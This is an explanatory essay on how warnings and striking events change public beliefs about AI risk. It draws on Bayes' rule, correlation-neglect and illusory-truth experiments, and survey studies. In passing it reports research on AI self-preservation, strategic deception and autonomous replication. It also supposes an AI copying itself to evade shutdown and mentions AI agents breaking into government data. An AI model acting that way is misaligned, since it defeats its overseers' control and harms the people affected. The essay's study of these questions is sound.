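# Persuading the public about AI risk: repeated warnings and decisive evidence

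## What does it mean to change someone's mind about AI risk?

AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) causes very large harm. Depending on the speaker, that harm may be mass unemployment, AI-assisted attacks, systems that nobody can control, or human extinction. Existential risk is a narrower term for the risk of human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of control over the future. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit organisation, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers signed it, as did the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which build highly capable AI systems.

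A warning is a statement that a danger exists, with or without new evidence for it. An exposure is one instance of reading, watching or hearing a message. Someone who meets the 2023 sentence in a newspaper, on the radio and in a friend's post has had three exposures to one warning. The public has had a great many exposures by now, and Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that these have produced little sustained pressure on governments. It is unclear whether more exposures to the same warnings would help.

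### Two expectations

Some people who warn about AI expect to change minds through repeated explanation. A listener half follows an explanation, hears it again from someone else, and is persuaded after enough repetition. The founder of PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt development of the most capable AI, defends this view in *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, describing the work of persuasion as hard conversations, petitions and a willingness to look odd to one's own family.

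Others expect people to discount explanations of the risk until something happens that they cannot dismiss. Writers on AI safety call such an event a warning shot. *Preparing for a warning shot* defines it as a public display of misalignment (an AI system acting against the intentions of the people who build or use it) that falls short of an existential catastrophe. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse*, a 2026 essay, uses Sputnik as its precedent. Americans already knew vaguely about the Soviet atom bomb, hydrogen bomb and missile test before the satellite went up on 4 October 1957. The National Science Foundation had received $3.5 million for its first full year, though its chief advocate, Vannevar Bush, had wanted $33.5 million. By 1959 its budget was three times the pre-Sputnik level. Even so, a US admiral dismissed the satellite as "a hunk of iron almost anyone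 could launch," and Sputnik is only one case, chosen because it worked as a warning.

The admiral's remark bears on what would count as decisive evidence, meaning an observation that the person judging it thinks is much more probable if a claim is true than if it is false. No event is decisive for everybody. A commenter on the PauseAI founder's post quotes the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who calls a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact or observation", because what alarms one observer is an easily patched bug to another. The founder makes a similar point with an imagined disaster in which an AI system in charge of intensive-care machines causes several thousand deaths. Early reports from individual hospitals blame a power cut, a bad firmware update or sabotage, and by the time investigators find the cause, many people have settled on a different one. These people think the deaths were about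 as probable whether AI is safe or dangerous, so the deaths don't change their minds. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* avoids this problem by defining a warning shot as convincing only if it persuades more than half of policymakers. Researchers can apply that definition after an event, but it doesn't help them identify in advance what kind of event would be convincing.

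A single event and years of earlier thinking can both help change the same person's mind. The PauseAI founder left a job in another field after watching ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, hold a conversation. The founder says that "most of the action happened beforehand in my head," having already worked out from years of reading about language and computing what a talking machine would imply.

### Why AI risk is a hard case

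Someone who doubts that nuclear war would be terrible can look at photographs of Hiroshima. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that anti-nuclear campaigners in 1983 could draw on two destroyed cities and millions of people's memories of the Second World War, whereas nobody has experienced anything like an AI takeover. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that over 100 experts helped to prepare, describes scenarios in which humans lose control of AI as "hypothesised".

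Researchers can observe pieces of such a scenario. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of behaviours such as strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication in systems available up to mid-2025. Three reviewers graded each study on whether it measured what it claimed to measure, covered the whole capability, and had findings that would carry over to real use. No study scored high on the last criterion. The overall grade for the evidence was "weakly plausible", which is not an estimate of the chance of disaster. Uuk and colleagues add that a realistic test of the most dangerous behaviours may never exist, because responsible researchers would not run it. A doubter who asks to see these behaviours directly is therefore asking for evidence that nobody should produce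 if the warnings are right.

In 2026, AI agents broke into government data and swarmed into outside repositories, as Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) mention in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. These incidents happened outside the laboratory, but they were far smaller than extinction, and reasonable people can disagree about how much they reveal about extinction risk.

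Lay people cannot easily settle questions about AI risk by asking experts, as they normally would with a technical question, because the experts disagree. Bengio and colleagues report that expert opinion on loss of control "varies greatly", and they attribute this to different forecasts of what AI systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will deploy them. Because the disagreement is about the future, one more laboratory result is unlikely to settle it.

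Who runs the tests can also affect how convincing the results are. According to Kalkar and colleagues, developers largely decide what gets assessed, who does the testing, who pays and what the public sees. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) identifies a "structural conflict of interest" in companies that compete on speed and must also judge whether their own systems are too risky to release. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed outside evaluators with employee-like privileges, but tensions soon followed over what those evaluators could publish. Even sound tests are weaker evidence for a suspicious reader, because a company might well publish a reassuring result whether or not its system were safe. Alarming results are also weak evidence for someone who expects campaigners to find danger everywhere, or companies to advertise how powerful their products are.

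### Four outcomes

Persuasion about AI risk involves four things to measure, though studies often describe it as one. Estimated probability is the chance a person gives an outcome. Confidence is how sure the person is of that estimate. Salience is how high the issue ranks among the person's concerns, regardless of what they believe about it. The fourth is support for a policy, or willingness to act by signing, voting, donating or complaining.

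Suppose Dilys, who runs a garden centre, puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 2% before a radio interview about AI and at 10% afterwards. She calls both figures guesses. When someone asks what worries her, she still mentions the rent, her mother's hip operation and the price of compost before AI. She also still opposes a pause in AI development because other countries would carry on. A researcher would report a fivefold rise after asking only for her estimate, but would report that the interview had failed after asking only about the pause. A week later, an AI break-in is widely reported in the news. AI moves up to third on her list of worries, but her estimate stays at 10% because she blames careless security staff.

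Real respondents show similar gaps. Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025 and found that AI ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem, although around 60% of people in various polls say loss of control concerns them. People in their focus groups cared a good deal about losing their jobs to AI but rarely connected this with politics, because they saw retraining as their own responsibility. So an issue can be highly salient without leading to action. Alarm also doesn't determine which policy a person will favour. Sputnik set off a race, and *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* concedes that an AI warning shot could do the same.

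In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked an audience about probability, confidence and priority separately, which is uncommon and useful. Changes in probability and changes in confidence were only weakly related (a correlation of 0.29 out of a possible 1). The priority question asked whether people agreed with the Center for AI Safety's sentence. People could agree without weighing AI risk against everyday concerns such as rent, so the answers are a poor guide to salience. Since 93% agreed before the event began, there was also little room for agreement to rise.

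### How researchers measure persuasion

To say that a message caused a change, a researcher needs to know what would have happened without it. In a randomised experiment, people are assigned by chance to a group that gets the message or to a control group that gets no message or an irrelevant one. Random assignment spreads other differences between people (age, politics, what news they saw that morning) roughly evenly across the groups. If the groups then differ by more than luck would explain, the message is the likely cause.

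Many experimenters also ask their question before trying to change people's minds. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), participants first stated their belief about a topic. They were then randomly assigned to see a warning or not, talked with a chatbot that tried to shift that belief, and answered again. Knowing each person's starting point makes small effects easier to detect, but people who remember their first answer may want to look consistent.

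A before-and-after comparison is much weaker without a control group. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience at a Harvard book event in March 2026, where Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that sufficiently advanced AI threatens human extinction. About 180 people came and 89 completed both surveys. Their average estimate of the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The respondents were self-selected, having chosen to spend an evening on the subject, and their median estimate before the talk was around 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers in a 2023 survey. There may also have been a demand effect, in which participants shift their answers toward what they guess the researcher hopes to find, because Soares was both the speaker and one of the researchers,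 and his preferred answer was obvious. Kestin and Soares acknowledge the social pressure, which anonymous polling reduces but cannot remove.

People's estimates also vary when they are asked the same question twice. In the largest round of AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, 20% of participants raised their estimate after reading one argument for AI risk and 15% lowered it. Some would have given a different number the second time anyway, and finding out how many would require a comparison group that read nothing in between.

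Experimenters can control for demand effects, in which participants give the answer they think the researchers want. In *The As-If Machine* (2026), an experiment on support for science funding, one group co-wrote with an AI tool a scenario in which cuts to training grants had left them waiting 14 months to see a specialist. A placebo group used the tool to write about something irrelevant, such as meeting a celebrity. Another group read a story about a girl whose cancer had been cured by a new therapy. The cancer story also makes the hoped-for answer easy to guess, so if participants were only giving that answer, it should raise support for funding about as much as the personal scenario.

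Comparing messages with one another also gives some protection against demand effects. In *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid*, 1,794 people each read one story of harm from AI. Concern rose after every story, and rose more when the story had an identifiable victim. Demand effects might explain much of the general rise, but they are less likely to explain the difference between stories. Trippenbach and colleagues only compared messages, without measuring belief. They repeatedly showed 1,063 Americans four messages from a set of 18 and asked them to pick the most and the least compelling. Existential risk ranked last of six themes, but a forced ranking has to put some theme last, even if all 18 messages would have changed minds.

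The weakest way to measure persuasion is to ask people whether a message has persuaded them. *We've automated x-risk-pilling people* describes a chatbot whose users were asked to rate how far it had changed their minds. A commenter objected that a rating of 10 out of 10 does not mean that a user has really been persuaded or will act differently.

Results come in two kinds of unit. Percentage points give the raw change: Dilys moved by eight. The unit can describe an average estimate, like the rise from 50.5% to 56.9% at Harvard, or the share of people who agree with something, like the rise from 93% to 96% on the priority question that evening, and the two are not comparable. For rating scales with no natural unit, researchers often report a standardised effect size, d:

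d = (average of message group − average of control group) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely individual answers spread. If the message group averages 26% and the control group 20%, with a standard deviation of 30 points, d is 6/30, or 0.2, which researchers usually call small. If the standard deviation is only 12 points, the same six-point difference gives a d of 6/12, or 0.5, which they call medium.

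### Counting exposures

These studies don't show how many exposures a person needs, because none of them varied the number. Suppose one exposure raises the average estimate by 3 points. If each later exposure adds as much, five exposures raise it by 15 points. If each adds half as much as the one before, five raise it by about 5.8 points, and the total stays below 6 however many follow. If later exposures add nothing, the total stays at 3. An experiment with only one exposure can't distinguish between these possibilities.

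A panel experiment, which questions the same people several times, can show whether a change of mind lasts. To measure the effect of repeated exposure, researchers must also randomly assign the number of exposures each person gets.

| Design | What it can show about exposures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised experiment with one message | Whether one exposure does more than none | What a second or a tenth would add |
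| Before-and-after survey, no control group | How answers shifted among those who took part | Whether the exposure caused the shift |
| Comparison of messages | Which message does better when people meet it once | Whether any of them beats silence, or gains from repetition |
| Panel experiment with one message | How long the effect of one exposure lasts | Whether a reminder would restore or enlarge it |
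| Panel experiment with a random number of exposures | Whether the effect grows, flattens or reverses | What happens where people choose their own reading and friends argue back |
| Polls before and after a public event | Whether opinion moved at about that time | How many reports each person met, and what else moved opinion |

Asking people how much they have already heard is an easier way to study repeated exposure, but the results are hard to interpret. At Harvard, the average estimate rose by 12 points among people who had heard a little about the arguments before and by 3 points among those who had heard a great deal. This looks like diminishing returns, but people had chosen how much to read, and those who read more may differ from the others in ways that affect the result. The groups began with similar estimates, so their starting points don't explain the gap, but other differences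 could. Exposures also vary in length and content. The Harvard evening counts as one exposure, but it included a 13-minute talk, 35 minutes of conversation with counterarguments, and 13 minutes of questions.

The single-event expectation is even harder to test, because researchers can't expose a random half of the population to an AI disaster. They have to wait for an event and compare polls. By then, most respondents will have encountered the event many times in headlines, interviews and arguments at work, and many of those encounters will have been warnings.

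## How much should one more warning count?

Ten warnings can justify a large change of mind or hardly any, depending on where they come from. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the size of the change that a piece of evidence justifies. Researchers can compare this with how much people actually change their minds, and several have tested whether people give repeated testimony too much weight when it all goes back to one source.

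### Bayes' rule with odds

The rule is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 5% gives odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. Updating takes one multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 raises the odds that the claim is true, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged. The probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds, so odds of 3 give a probability of 3/4, or 75%.

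Suppose Gethin puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction at 5%, then hears an AI researcher warn about it on the radio. He thinks the researcher had a 60% chance of giving such a warning if the danger is real and a 40% chance if it isn't, since some people are pessimistic anyway and radio producers like pessimistic guests. The likelihood ratio is 60/40, or 1.5, so his odds go from 1/19 to 1.5/19 and his estimate rises from 5% to about 7%.

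Over the next month he hears the same warning from nine more researchers, each of whom reached that view separately. He gives each warning a ratio of 1.5, and the ten ratios multiply to about 58. His odds are now about 3 to 1, and his estimate is 75%.

If the other nine warnings are newspaper quotes from the first researcher, Gethin should stay at 7%. Having heard the interview, he would expect newspapers to quote it whether or not the researcher is right, so each quote has a ratio of 1. He can multiply by 1.5 every time only if the warnings are independent, meaning that if he already knew whether the claim was true, hearing one warning would not change how likely he thought the next one was. Most real warnings fall in between. For example, ten researchers may have read the same three books but checked the arguments in different ways. If each warning after the first has a ratio of 1.1, all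 ten together raise his estimate to about 16%.

| What Gethin meets | Calculation of the odds | His estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| One warning with a ratio of 1.5 | 1/19 × 1.5 | 7% |
| Ten independent warnings, each with a ratio of 1.5 | 1/19 × 1.5¹⁰ | 75% |
| The same warning ten times from one source | 1/19 × 1.5 × 1⁹ | 7% |
| One finding with a ratio of 50 | 1/19 × 50 | 72% |
| That finding, if he suspects staging (ratio 1.2) | 1/19 × 1.2 | 6% |

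A finding with a ratio of 50 is worth slightly less than ten independent warnings. In principle, many warnings can therefore shift a person's beliefs as much as one striking event, if the warnings are independent and the event is hard to explain away.

The number of percentage points a warning adds also depends on the listener's starting estimate. The first independent warning adds just over 2 points to Gethin's estimate and the eighth adds 10, although both have the same ratio. A researcher who looked only at percentage points might think that he had ignored the early warnings and then given in. Someone who starts at 0.1% would reach only about 5% after the same ten warnings, which is roughly where Gethin began. If Gethin also hears eight independent experts say there is nothing to fear, and gives each of them a ratio of 2/3, they cancel eight of the warnings and leave him at about 11%.

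### Rival explanations

Suppose an AI system, in its developer's own test, copied itself to another computer to avoid a shutdown. The last two rows of the table both describe this finding. Gethin thinks an honestly run test would have a 50% chance of producing this result if AI is as dangerous as people have warned, and a 1% chance if it isn't, which is a ratio of 50.

Now suppose he also thinks there is a 70% chance that the company would stage such a result whether or not AI is dangerous, to advertise how powerful its product is. If AI is dangerous, the probability of seeing the result is 70% plus half of the remaining 30%, or 85%. If AI isn't dangerous, it is 70% plus a hundredth of the remaining 30%, or 70.3%. The ratio falls to about 1.2, and his estimate rises only from 5% to 6%.

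Even a much milder suspicion, a 10% chance of staging, lowers the ratio from 50 to about 5, and Gethin ends at 21%. No result from that company could then have a ratio above 10, however frightening, because he would have at least a 10% chance of seeing it even if the claim were false. He would therefore learn little from a second, more dramatic demonstration by the same company. He would learn more if a team with no reason to stage anything repeated the test, or if the company released records that other people could check.

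An observation is decisive only for a listener who has no other good explanation for it. Staging is one rival explanation, and the power cut in the imagined intensive-care disaster is another.

Gethin's sister Nia also starts at 5%, but she trusts the company not to fake its tests. After seeing the same finding, she is at 72% and he is at 6%. Neither has made an arithmetic mistake, and showing them the finding again won't bring them closer, because they disagree about the company. They can't use Bayes' rule to check whether 70% was a sensible figure for the chance of staging. Gethin may be unreasonably suspicious or Nia unreasonably trusting, and they would need evidence about the company's record to find out.

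### Do people discount a shared source?

More than 80% of the climate-denying blogs in a 2018 analysis relied on a single self-described expert on polar bears, who had never done any relevant research. A reader who found the same claim on ten of those blogs had good reason to count it as one piece of evidence, because the blogs shared a source.

Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, tested whether people make this correction in a task with an exact right answer. Participants, mostly students at the University of Bonn, estimated how many items an imaginary container held and earned more money for more accurate answers. Four computers, A to D, each produced an estimate that was noisy but right on average. One group saw all four estimates. The other saw A's estimate and three averages: A with B, A with C, and A with D. Before starting, they had to calculate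 some of these averages correctly, so they knew that A's estimate was part of everything they saw. They could recover the four original estimates with simple arithmetic, so both groups had the same information.

In one round the computers produced 12, 9, 10 and 0, and the best estimate was their average, 7.75. People in the group with the averages saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. Someone who took these at face value would answer 9.88, because A's 12 is included in all four numbers. The median answer was 8 among people who saw the separate estimates and 9.1 among those who saw the averages. The groups differed significantly in nine of the ten rounds, in the direction expected from double-counting. The mistake cost people about €2.70, almost half of what they typically earned for accuracy. When Enke and Zimmermann tripled the payment, people spent longer on the task but double-counted just as much.

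Economists call this mistake correlation neglect. Enke and Zimmermann scored each person from 0, for someone who fully corrected for the shared source, to 1, for someone who took the averages at face value. The median score, reported in their appendix, was 0.68 for the group given the averages and 0.05 for the group given separate estimates. But most people scored close to 0 or 1, so the median describes few of them well. People with better school grades and higher scores on a reasoning test double-counted less.

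Most of the difficulty was in noticing the problem. With only two computers and two messages, the median score fell to 0.00. When Enke and Zimmermann sent people four overlapping messages instead, still with two computers and equally easy arithmetic, the average score rose by 0.34. In another version, people alternated between rounds with separate estimates and rounds with averages, which drew their attention to the difference. The average score fell from 0.54 to 0.29 without anyone teaching them mathematics.

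Double-counting made people's answers too high when A's number was high and too low when it was low, so it doesn't always make people too alarmed. By the same logic, people who hear one confident reassurance through several channels would end up too calm.

### Experts and bears

For news readers, noticing that several articles quote the same person is a more common task than working out what went into an average. *The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019) reports five experiments on this, each with 240 people recruited online. In the first, people read invented news articles about Japan's economy and rated, from 0 to 100, how far they agreed that it would keep improving. One group read four optimistic articles that each cited a different expert, another read four that all cited the same expert, and a comparison group read only one optimistic article. Everyone also read one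 pessimistic article.

Agreement was 15 points higher with four experts than in the comparison group, and 13 points higher with one expert cited four times. The 2-point difference between four experts and one could easily be due to chance. Most participants could pick out the experts they had read about, so they hadn't simply overlooked the names. Yousif and colleagues found the same pattern among only those participants who identified every source correctly.

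Those readers have a reasonable excuse. If four journalists each looked for an expert and chose the same one, that person may be unusually good, in which case each repeat deserves a ratio somewhat above 1. Yousif and colleagues tried to remove this excuse by replacing the journalists with students writing essays about a Swedish tax policy. Each supporting essay contained the same six facts, so additional essays added no new information. Four essays citing one source still raised agreement by 11 points over a single essay, while four essays citing four sources raised it by 12. Yousif and colleagues concede that the students might still have chosen the most persuasive source they could find, but the students had little expertise to judge whether it was reliable.

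In another experiment, Yousif and colleagues asked people whether they would find articles more believable if they had different sources or shared one. Half chose different sources, a third saw no difference, and 16% chose a shared source. Even people who had just said that different sources were more believable gave similar ratings in both cases. Their agreement was 20 points above the comparison group's when the articles had four sources and 14 points above it when they had one. Yousif and colleagues treat this as further evidence of the illusion because the 6-point gap was not statistically significant. But with only 79 people, the comparison could easily have missed a real gap of that size, so it is weak evidence that these people ignore whether articles share a source.

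In the last experiment, the articles were about whether a bear had appeared at a high school. Four articles quoting four student witnesses raised agreement by 23 points, but four articles quoting one witness raised it by only 4. People can evidently discount a shared source when repeating it clearly adds no evidence, as when several newspapers quote the same eyewitness. A report that an AI system broke into a database resembles the bear sighting, because someone either saw the evidence or didn't. A forecast that AI will cause human extinction is more like the forecast about Japan's economy, so readers may be more likely to mistake one much-quoted expert for a consensus. This is an extrapolation, since Yousif and colleagues tested neither kind of claim about AI.

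### Adding more posts

Yousif and colleagues showed participants at most four articles on the same side. Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, went up to ten. Their participants read mock social media posts from different news outlets about genetically modified crops. They first saw one post in favour and one against, then three rounds of three more posts in favour, and rated their agreement after each round. One group's supporting posts each cited a different expert at a different institution, while the other group's all cited the same expert in slightly different words.

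After four supporting posts, agreement had risen by similar amounts in the two groups, much as in the experiment on Japan's economy. After that, it kept rising among people who saw new experts and levelled off among people who kept seeing the same one. This pattern appeared in the answers of 132 people in the first experiment, and again in a second experiment with 146 people and posts opposing the crops. Connor Desai and colleagues measured the evidence for the divergence with Bayes factors, which work like likelihood ratios for comparing statistical models. The Bayes factor was about 7 in the first experiment, which they call moderate evidence, and 38 in the second, which is stronger.

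So hearing from the same expert a tenth time added little, but hearing from a tenth expert still had some effect. Both results are close to what Bayes' rule implies, although people kept responding to the single expert for too long. A fully rational reader would have stopped after the first post, unless they took being quoted often as evidence in itself.

These results conflict with those of Enke and Zimmermann, who found that additional messages made people worse at allowing for a shared source. The difference may come from how visible the source was. In the container task, A's number was hidden inside averages, and each additional average made the calculation harder. In the social media task, the same name appeared repeatedly, and by the seventh post it was hard to miss. Connor Desai and colleagues also excluded people who couldn't correctly recall whether they had seen one expert or several,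 so their result may not apply to people who don't notice the repetition, such as someone scrolling quickly past headlines. They tested only one topic, which they chose because few people hold strong views on it, and more people hold strong views on AI.

Other experiments suggest that people differ widely in how they treat shared sources. Connor Desai and colleagues describe a study by Alister and colleagues in which only 23% of participants consistently gave more weight to independent experts. A sample's average can therefore show slight discounting when a minority discounts heavily and most people don't discount at all. This fits the two clusters that Enke and Zimmermann found among their students.

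### One voice or three

Repetition can also change what people think others believe. Weaver, Garcia and colleagues (2007), in *Inferring the Popularity of an Opinion From Its Familiarity*, gave 177 students comments from an invented discussion group about preserving open land in New Jersey. Some read one comment by a man called Jim, some read three supportive comments by Jim, and others read the same three comments attributed to Jim, Mark and John. The students then estimated how many New Jersey homeowners supported preservation. Their average estimates were 57% after one comment, 66% after three from Jim and 72% after three from different people.

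Weaver and colleagues report that, on average across six experiments, one person repeating an opinion three times had 90% of the influence of three people. This figure appears to compare the whole ratings. In the New Jersey experiment, the estimate was 66 when Jim repeated himself and 72 when three people spoke, a ratio of about 91%, but by that measure a single comment already has 79% of the influence of three people. The gain over a single comment is a more informative measure. Three people raised the estimate by 15 points and Jim's repetition raised it by 9, about 60% as much, which is still a lot given that he told us only his own opinion.

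The repeated comments didn't need to contain anything new. In another experiment, 305 people read an e-mail from a member of a fictitious Belgian political party, and some saw two extra copies, apparently because of a quirk in the e-mail software. The copies raised their estimate of support within the party from 38% to 44%, even among people who knew the copies were identical. Weaver and colleagues attribute this to familiarity, which also contributes to the illusory truth effect, the tendency to rate a statement as truer if you have encountered it before. When an opinion feels familiar, people seem to infer that many others hold it.

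Prior knowledge protected people from the effect of repetition, but only briefly. When the speaker belonged to the US Republican Party, whose position on abortion the students already knew, repetition did not change their estimates of what Republicans thought. In another experiment, Princeton students read comments in favour of opening professional schools at Princeton, an idea they knew to be unpopular there. Students who answered immediately were not swayed when one person repeated the opinion. Students who first spent about five minutes reading an unrelated science article rated support on campus at 4.4 out of 7 after three comments from one person, compared with 3.6 after one comment. Apparently the opinion still felt familiar to them, but they had lost track of why.

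These experiments measured whether people thought a group held an opinion, not whether they had come to hold it themselves. Weaver and colleagues describe a 1981 experiment in which Harkins and Petty did ask for people's own views. A student who made three arguments for compulsory final exams persuaded other students no more than the same student making one. Repetition from a single speaker can apparently make an opinion seem common without making it convincing. A campaigner who gives the same interview fifty times might leave Gethin thinking that half the country is worried about AI while his own estimate stays at 7%.

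### Acting on a warning

Believing that others are worried may matter more when someone has to act on AI risk, such as by signing a petition or going to a meeting. Sociologists call something a simple contagion if contact with one person is usually enough to pass it on, and a complex contagion if it usually takes contact with several people who have already adopted it. In *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment*, Centola (2010) classes information, like disease, as a simple contagion and argues that many behaviours are complex contagions.

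To test this, Centola recruited 1,528 people to an online health community and gave each six or eight anonymous "health buddies". Participants couldn't write to their buddies, but whenever a buddy registered for a new health forum, they received an e-mail inviting them to join too. Centola randomly assigned people to one of two kinds of network. In a clustered network, a person's buddies were often one another's buddies too. In a random network, each buddy connected the person to a different part of the community. Everyone within a trial had the same number of buddies, so only the pattern of connections varied.

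Across six three-week trials, the forum reached an average of 54% of people in the clustered networks and 38% in the random ones, and it spread more than four times as fast in the clustered networks. A simple contagion should instead spread faster in a random network, because each new adopter reaches people who haven't heard yet, while many invitations in a clustered network go to people who already have one. People were significantly more likely to register after a second invitation than after only one. A third invitation added a smaller increase, and later ones had no significant effect, although few people received that many. Fewer than 15% of people who registered after one invitation ever returned to the forum, compared with over 30% after two and 40% after three.

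Joining a forum or signing a petition differs from accepting a claim because its value depends on whether other people do it too. An empty forum is dull, and signing a petition that gets only three signatures is embarrassing. Suppose two of Gethin's friends sign a petition to pause AI development because they heard the same podcast. He should count them as only one source of evidence about extinction, but he would still have two people to sit with at a public meeting. Someone can therefore be fully persuaded by one good argument and still do nothing about it until a few friends have acted.

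Centola's experiment doesn't show that the invitations had to come from different people. Each buddy sent only one, so anyone with two invitations had heard from two people and also received two reminders. An experiment in which one buddy sometimes wrote twice would separate the effect of a second person from that of a second reminder. The figures for return visits are weaker evidence still, because Centola did not randomly assign how many invitations each person received before joining. Registering was also free and took little effort. Centola expects people to need more encouragement from others when a behaviour is costly, difficult or contrary to local norms, but the experiment did not test such a behaviour.

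Historical cases suggest that the pattern may extend to harder choices. A profile of Centola in The Penn Gazette (2019) describes how birth control spread through close-knit groups in Korea, and reports his view that social media might have been more likely to make the campaign fail than to speed it up. If this account is right, an organiser who wants people in Gethin's village to write to their member of parliament should start with several who know one another. Someone who only wants people to hear about a new finding would do better to tell the same number of people who don't know one another, spread across the county.

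## What does repeating the same message do to belief?

Repeating an opinion can make it seem more common, as it did with the copied e-mails. Repetition can also make people more likely to believe a statement themselves, which is called the illusory truth effect. Psychologists have studied this effect since the 1970s, mostly with trivia. In studies that repeat persuasive messages or warnings, belief sometimes rises at first and then falls.

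### Why familiar statements seem truer

*The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* (Hassan and Barber, 2021) describes the experiment in which Hasher and colleagues first reported the effect. In each of three sessions, participants rated how true a list of plausible statements seemed. Some were true, such as that lithium is the lightest metal, and some were false, such as that the capybara (a rodent) is the largest marsupial. In the second and third sessions, half the statements were repeats and half were new. Participants rated the repeated statements as truer each time, and the increase was as large for false statements as for true ones.

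The most common explanation is processing fluency, meaning how easily the mind takes something in. A sentence is easier to read the second time. People notice the ease but not its source, and take it as a sign that the sentence is true. Clear print and clear speech also raise truth ratings, even without repetition. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers have also reversed the illusory truth effect by getting participants to associate ease with falsehood.

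Judging whether a statement is true by how easy it is to process is often sensible. If most of what a person hears is true, a statement they have met before is more likely to be true than one they haven't. But repetition can also make a statement easier to process without teaching the person anything new, as when they read the same sentence from the same source twice.

The effect is reliable but modest. In 2010, a meta-analysis by Dechêne and colleagues pooled 51 studies and found that people believed repeated statements more than new ones, by about half a standard deviation. Ye and colleagues pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants and estimated the difference at 0.37 of a standard deviation, after correcting for signs that small studies with weak or negative results were missing from the literature. An earlier review found that 96% of studies on the effect reported statistically significant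 results, which is suspiciously high.

Repetition had less effect when people had a reason to think about accuracy. Among participants who judged whether each statement was true when they first saw it, the effect was 0.10, which is hard to distinguish from zero. Among those who had just read the statements, it was 0.47. For news headlines, the effect was 0.17. When participants first saw a statement with a sign that it was false, such as a correction or a note that the source was unreliable, they later rated it as slightly less true than statements they had never seen.

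This may limit how much repetition increases belief in warnings about AI. Someone who hears for the first time that AI could kill everyone probably considers whether it is true, which few people do with a fact about lithium. If so, hearing the warning again may do little to make it more believable. Someone who first hears it from a presenter rolling her eyes might even find it less believable the next time. Both predictions are extrapolations, since Ye and colleagues did not examine claims about AI.

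Udry and Barber (2024), in *The illusory truth effect*, report that repetition increases belief even in implausible claims and claims that contradict what people already know. But according to *Introducing the Truth Effect Database (TED)*, the effect appears reliably only when people judge familiar and unfamiliar statements side by side. Familiarity may therefore not help listeners choose between "AI could end humanity" and "AI doom is hype" if they have heard both equally often.

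### Up to twenty-seven exposures

Ye and colleagues left out studies in which people saw a statement more than once before rating it, so their average can't show how much a fifth or a tenth exposure adds. Hassan and Barber tested this in two experiments. People recruited online read trivia statements, such as the length of a giraffe's pregnancy, and rated how interesting each was. In the first experiment, each statement appeared one, three, five, seven or nine times in random order, for a total of 250 readings in about 55 minutes. A week later, participants rated the truth of 100 statements, half of them new, from 1 (not truthful) to 6 (very truthful). The second experiment showed statements up to 27 times, for a total of 440 readings. All the statements were true, but Hassan and Barber chose ones that few people would know.

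| Times shown a week earlier | Average truth rating, first experiment | Average truth rating, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (new) | 3.76 | 3.64 |
| 1 | 4.27 | 4.26 |
| 3 | 4.51 | not tested |
| 5 | 4.49 | not tested |
| 7 | 4.49 | not tested |
| 9 | 4.69 | 4.78 |
| 18 | not tested | 4.72 |
| 27 | not tested | 4.87 |

The first showing raised belief the most, by 0.5 points in one experiment and 0.6 in the other. Hassan and Barber call this the effect of the second encounter, because people saw the statement again when they rated it. Eight more showings added 0.4 and 0.5 points. In the second experiment, a further 18 showings added 0.09 points, which could easily be due to chance. After 27 showings, the average rating was still more than a point below the top of the scale.

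Hassan and Barber describe the rise as logarithmic, which means that each further gain of the same size takes more showings than the last. They used the logarithm of n + 1, where n is the number of showings in the first session. (They added 1 because zero has no logarithm.) On this measure, the gain from going from a showings to b showings is:

gain = k × log((b + 1) ÷ (a + 1))

where k is a constant that depends on the rating scale. Going from 1 showing to 3 takes n + 1 from 2 to 4. Going from 9 to 19 takes it from 10 to 20. Both are doublings, so two extra showings early on add as much as ten later. After 19 showings, a person would need 20 more for another gain of that size.

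Hassan and Barber mention that Donald Trump falsely claimed 86 times that construction of a US-Mexico border wall had begun. If the formula held for that many repetitions, half of the total effect on a listener who heard all 86 would have occurred by about the eighth.

The data are better evidence that the curve flattens than that it is exactly logarithmic. Hassan and Barber compared a logarithmic curve only with a straight line. In the second experiment, ratings correlated on average 0.56 with the logarithm of the number of showings and 0.47 with the number itself. But a logarithmic curve would rise about one and a half times as much between 9 and 27 showings as between 0 and 1, and the actual rise was about a seventh as large. Ratings may stop rising at around nine showings. The final samples were also small, at 51 and 57 people, because more than 40% of those who finished the first session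 either didn't complete the second or failed an attention check.

### A month later

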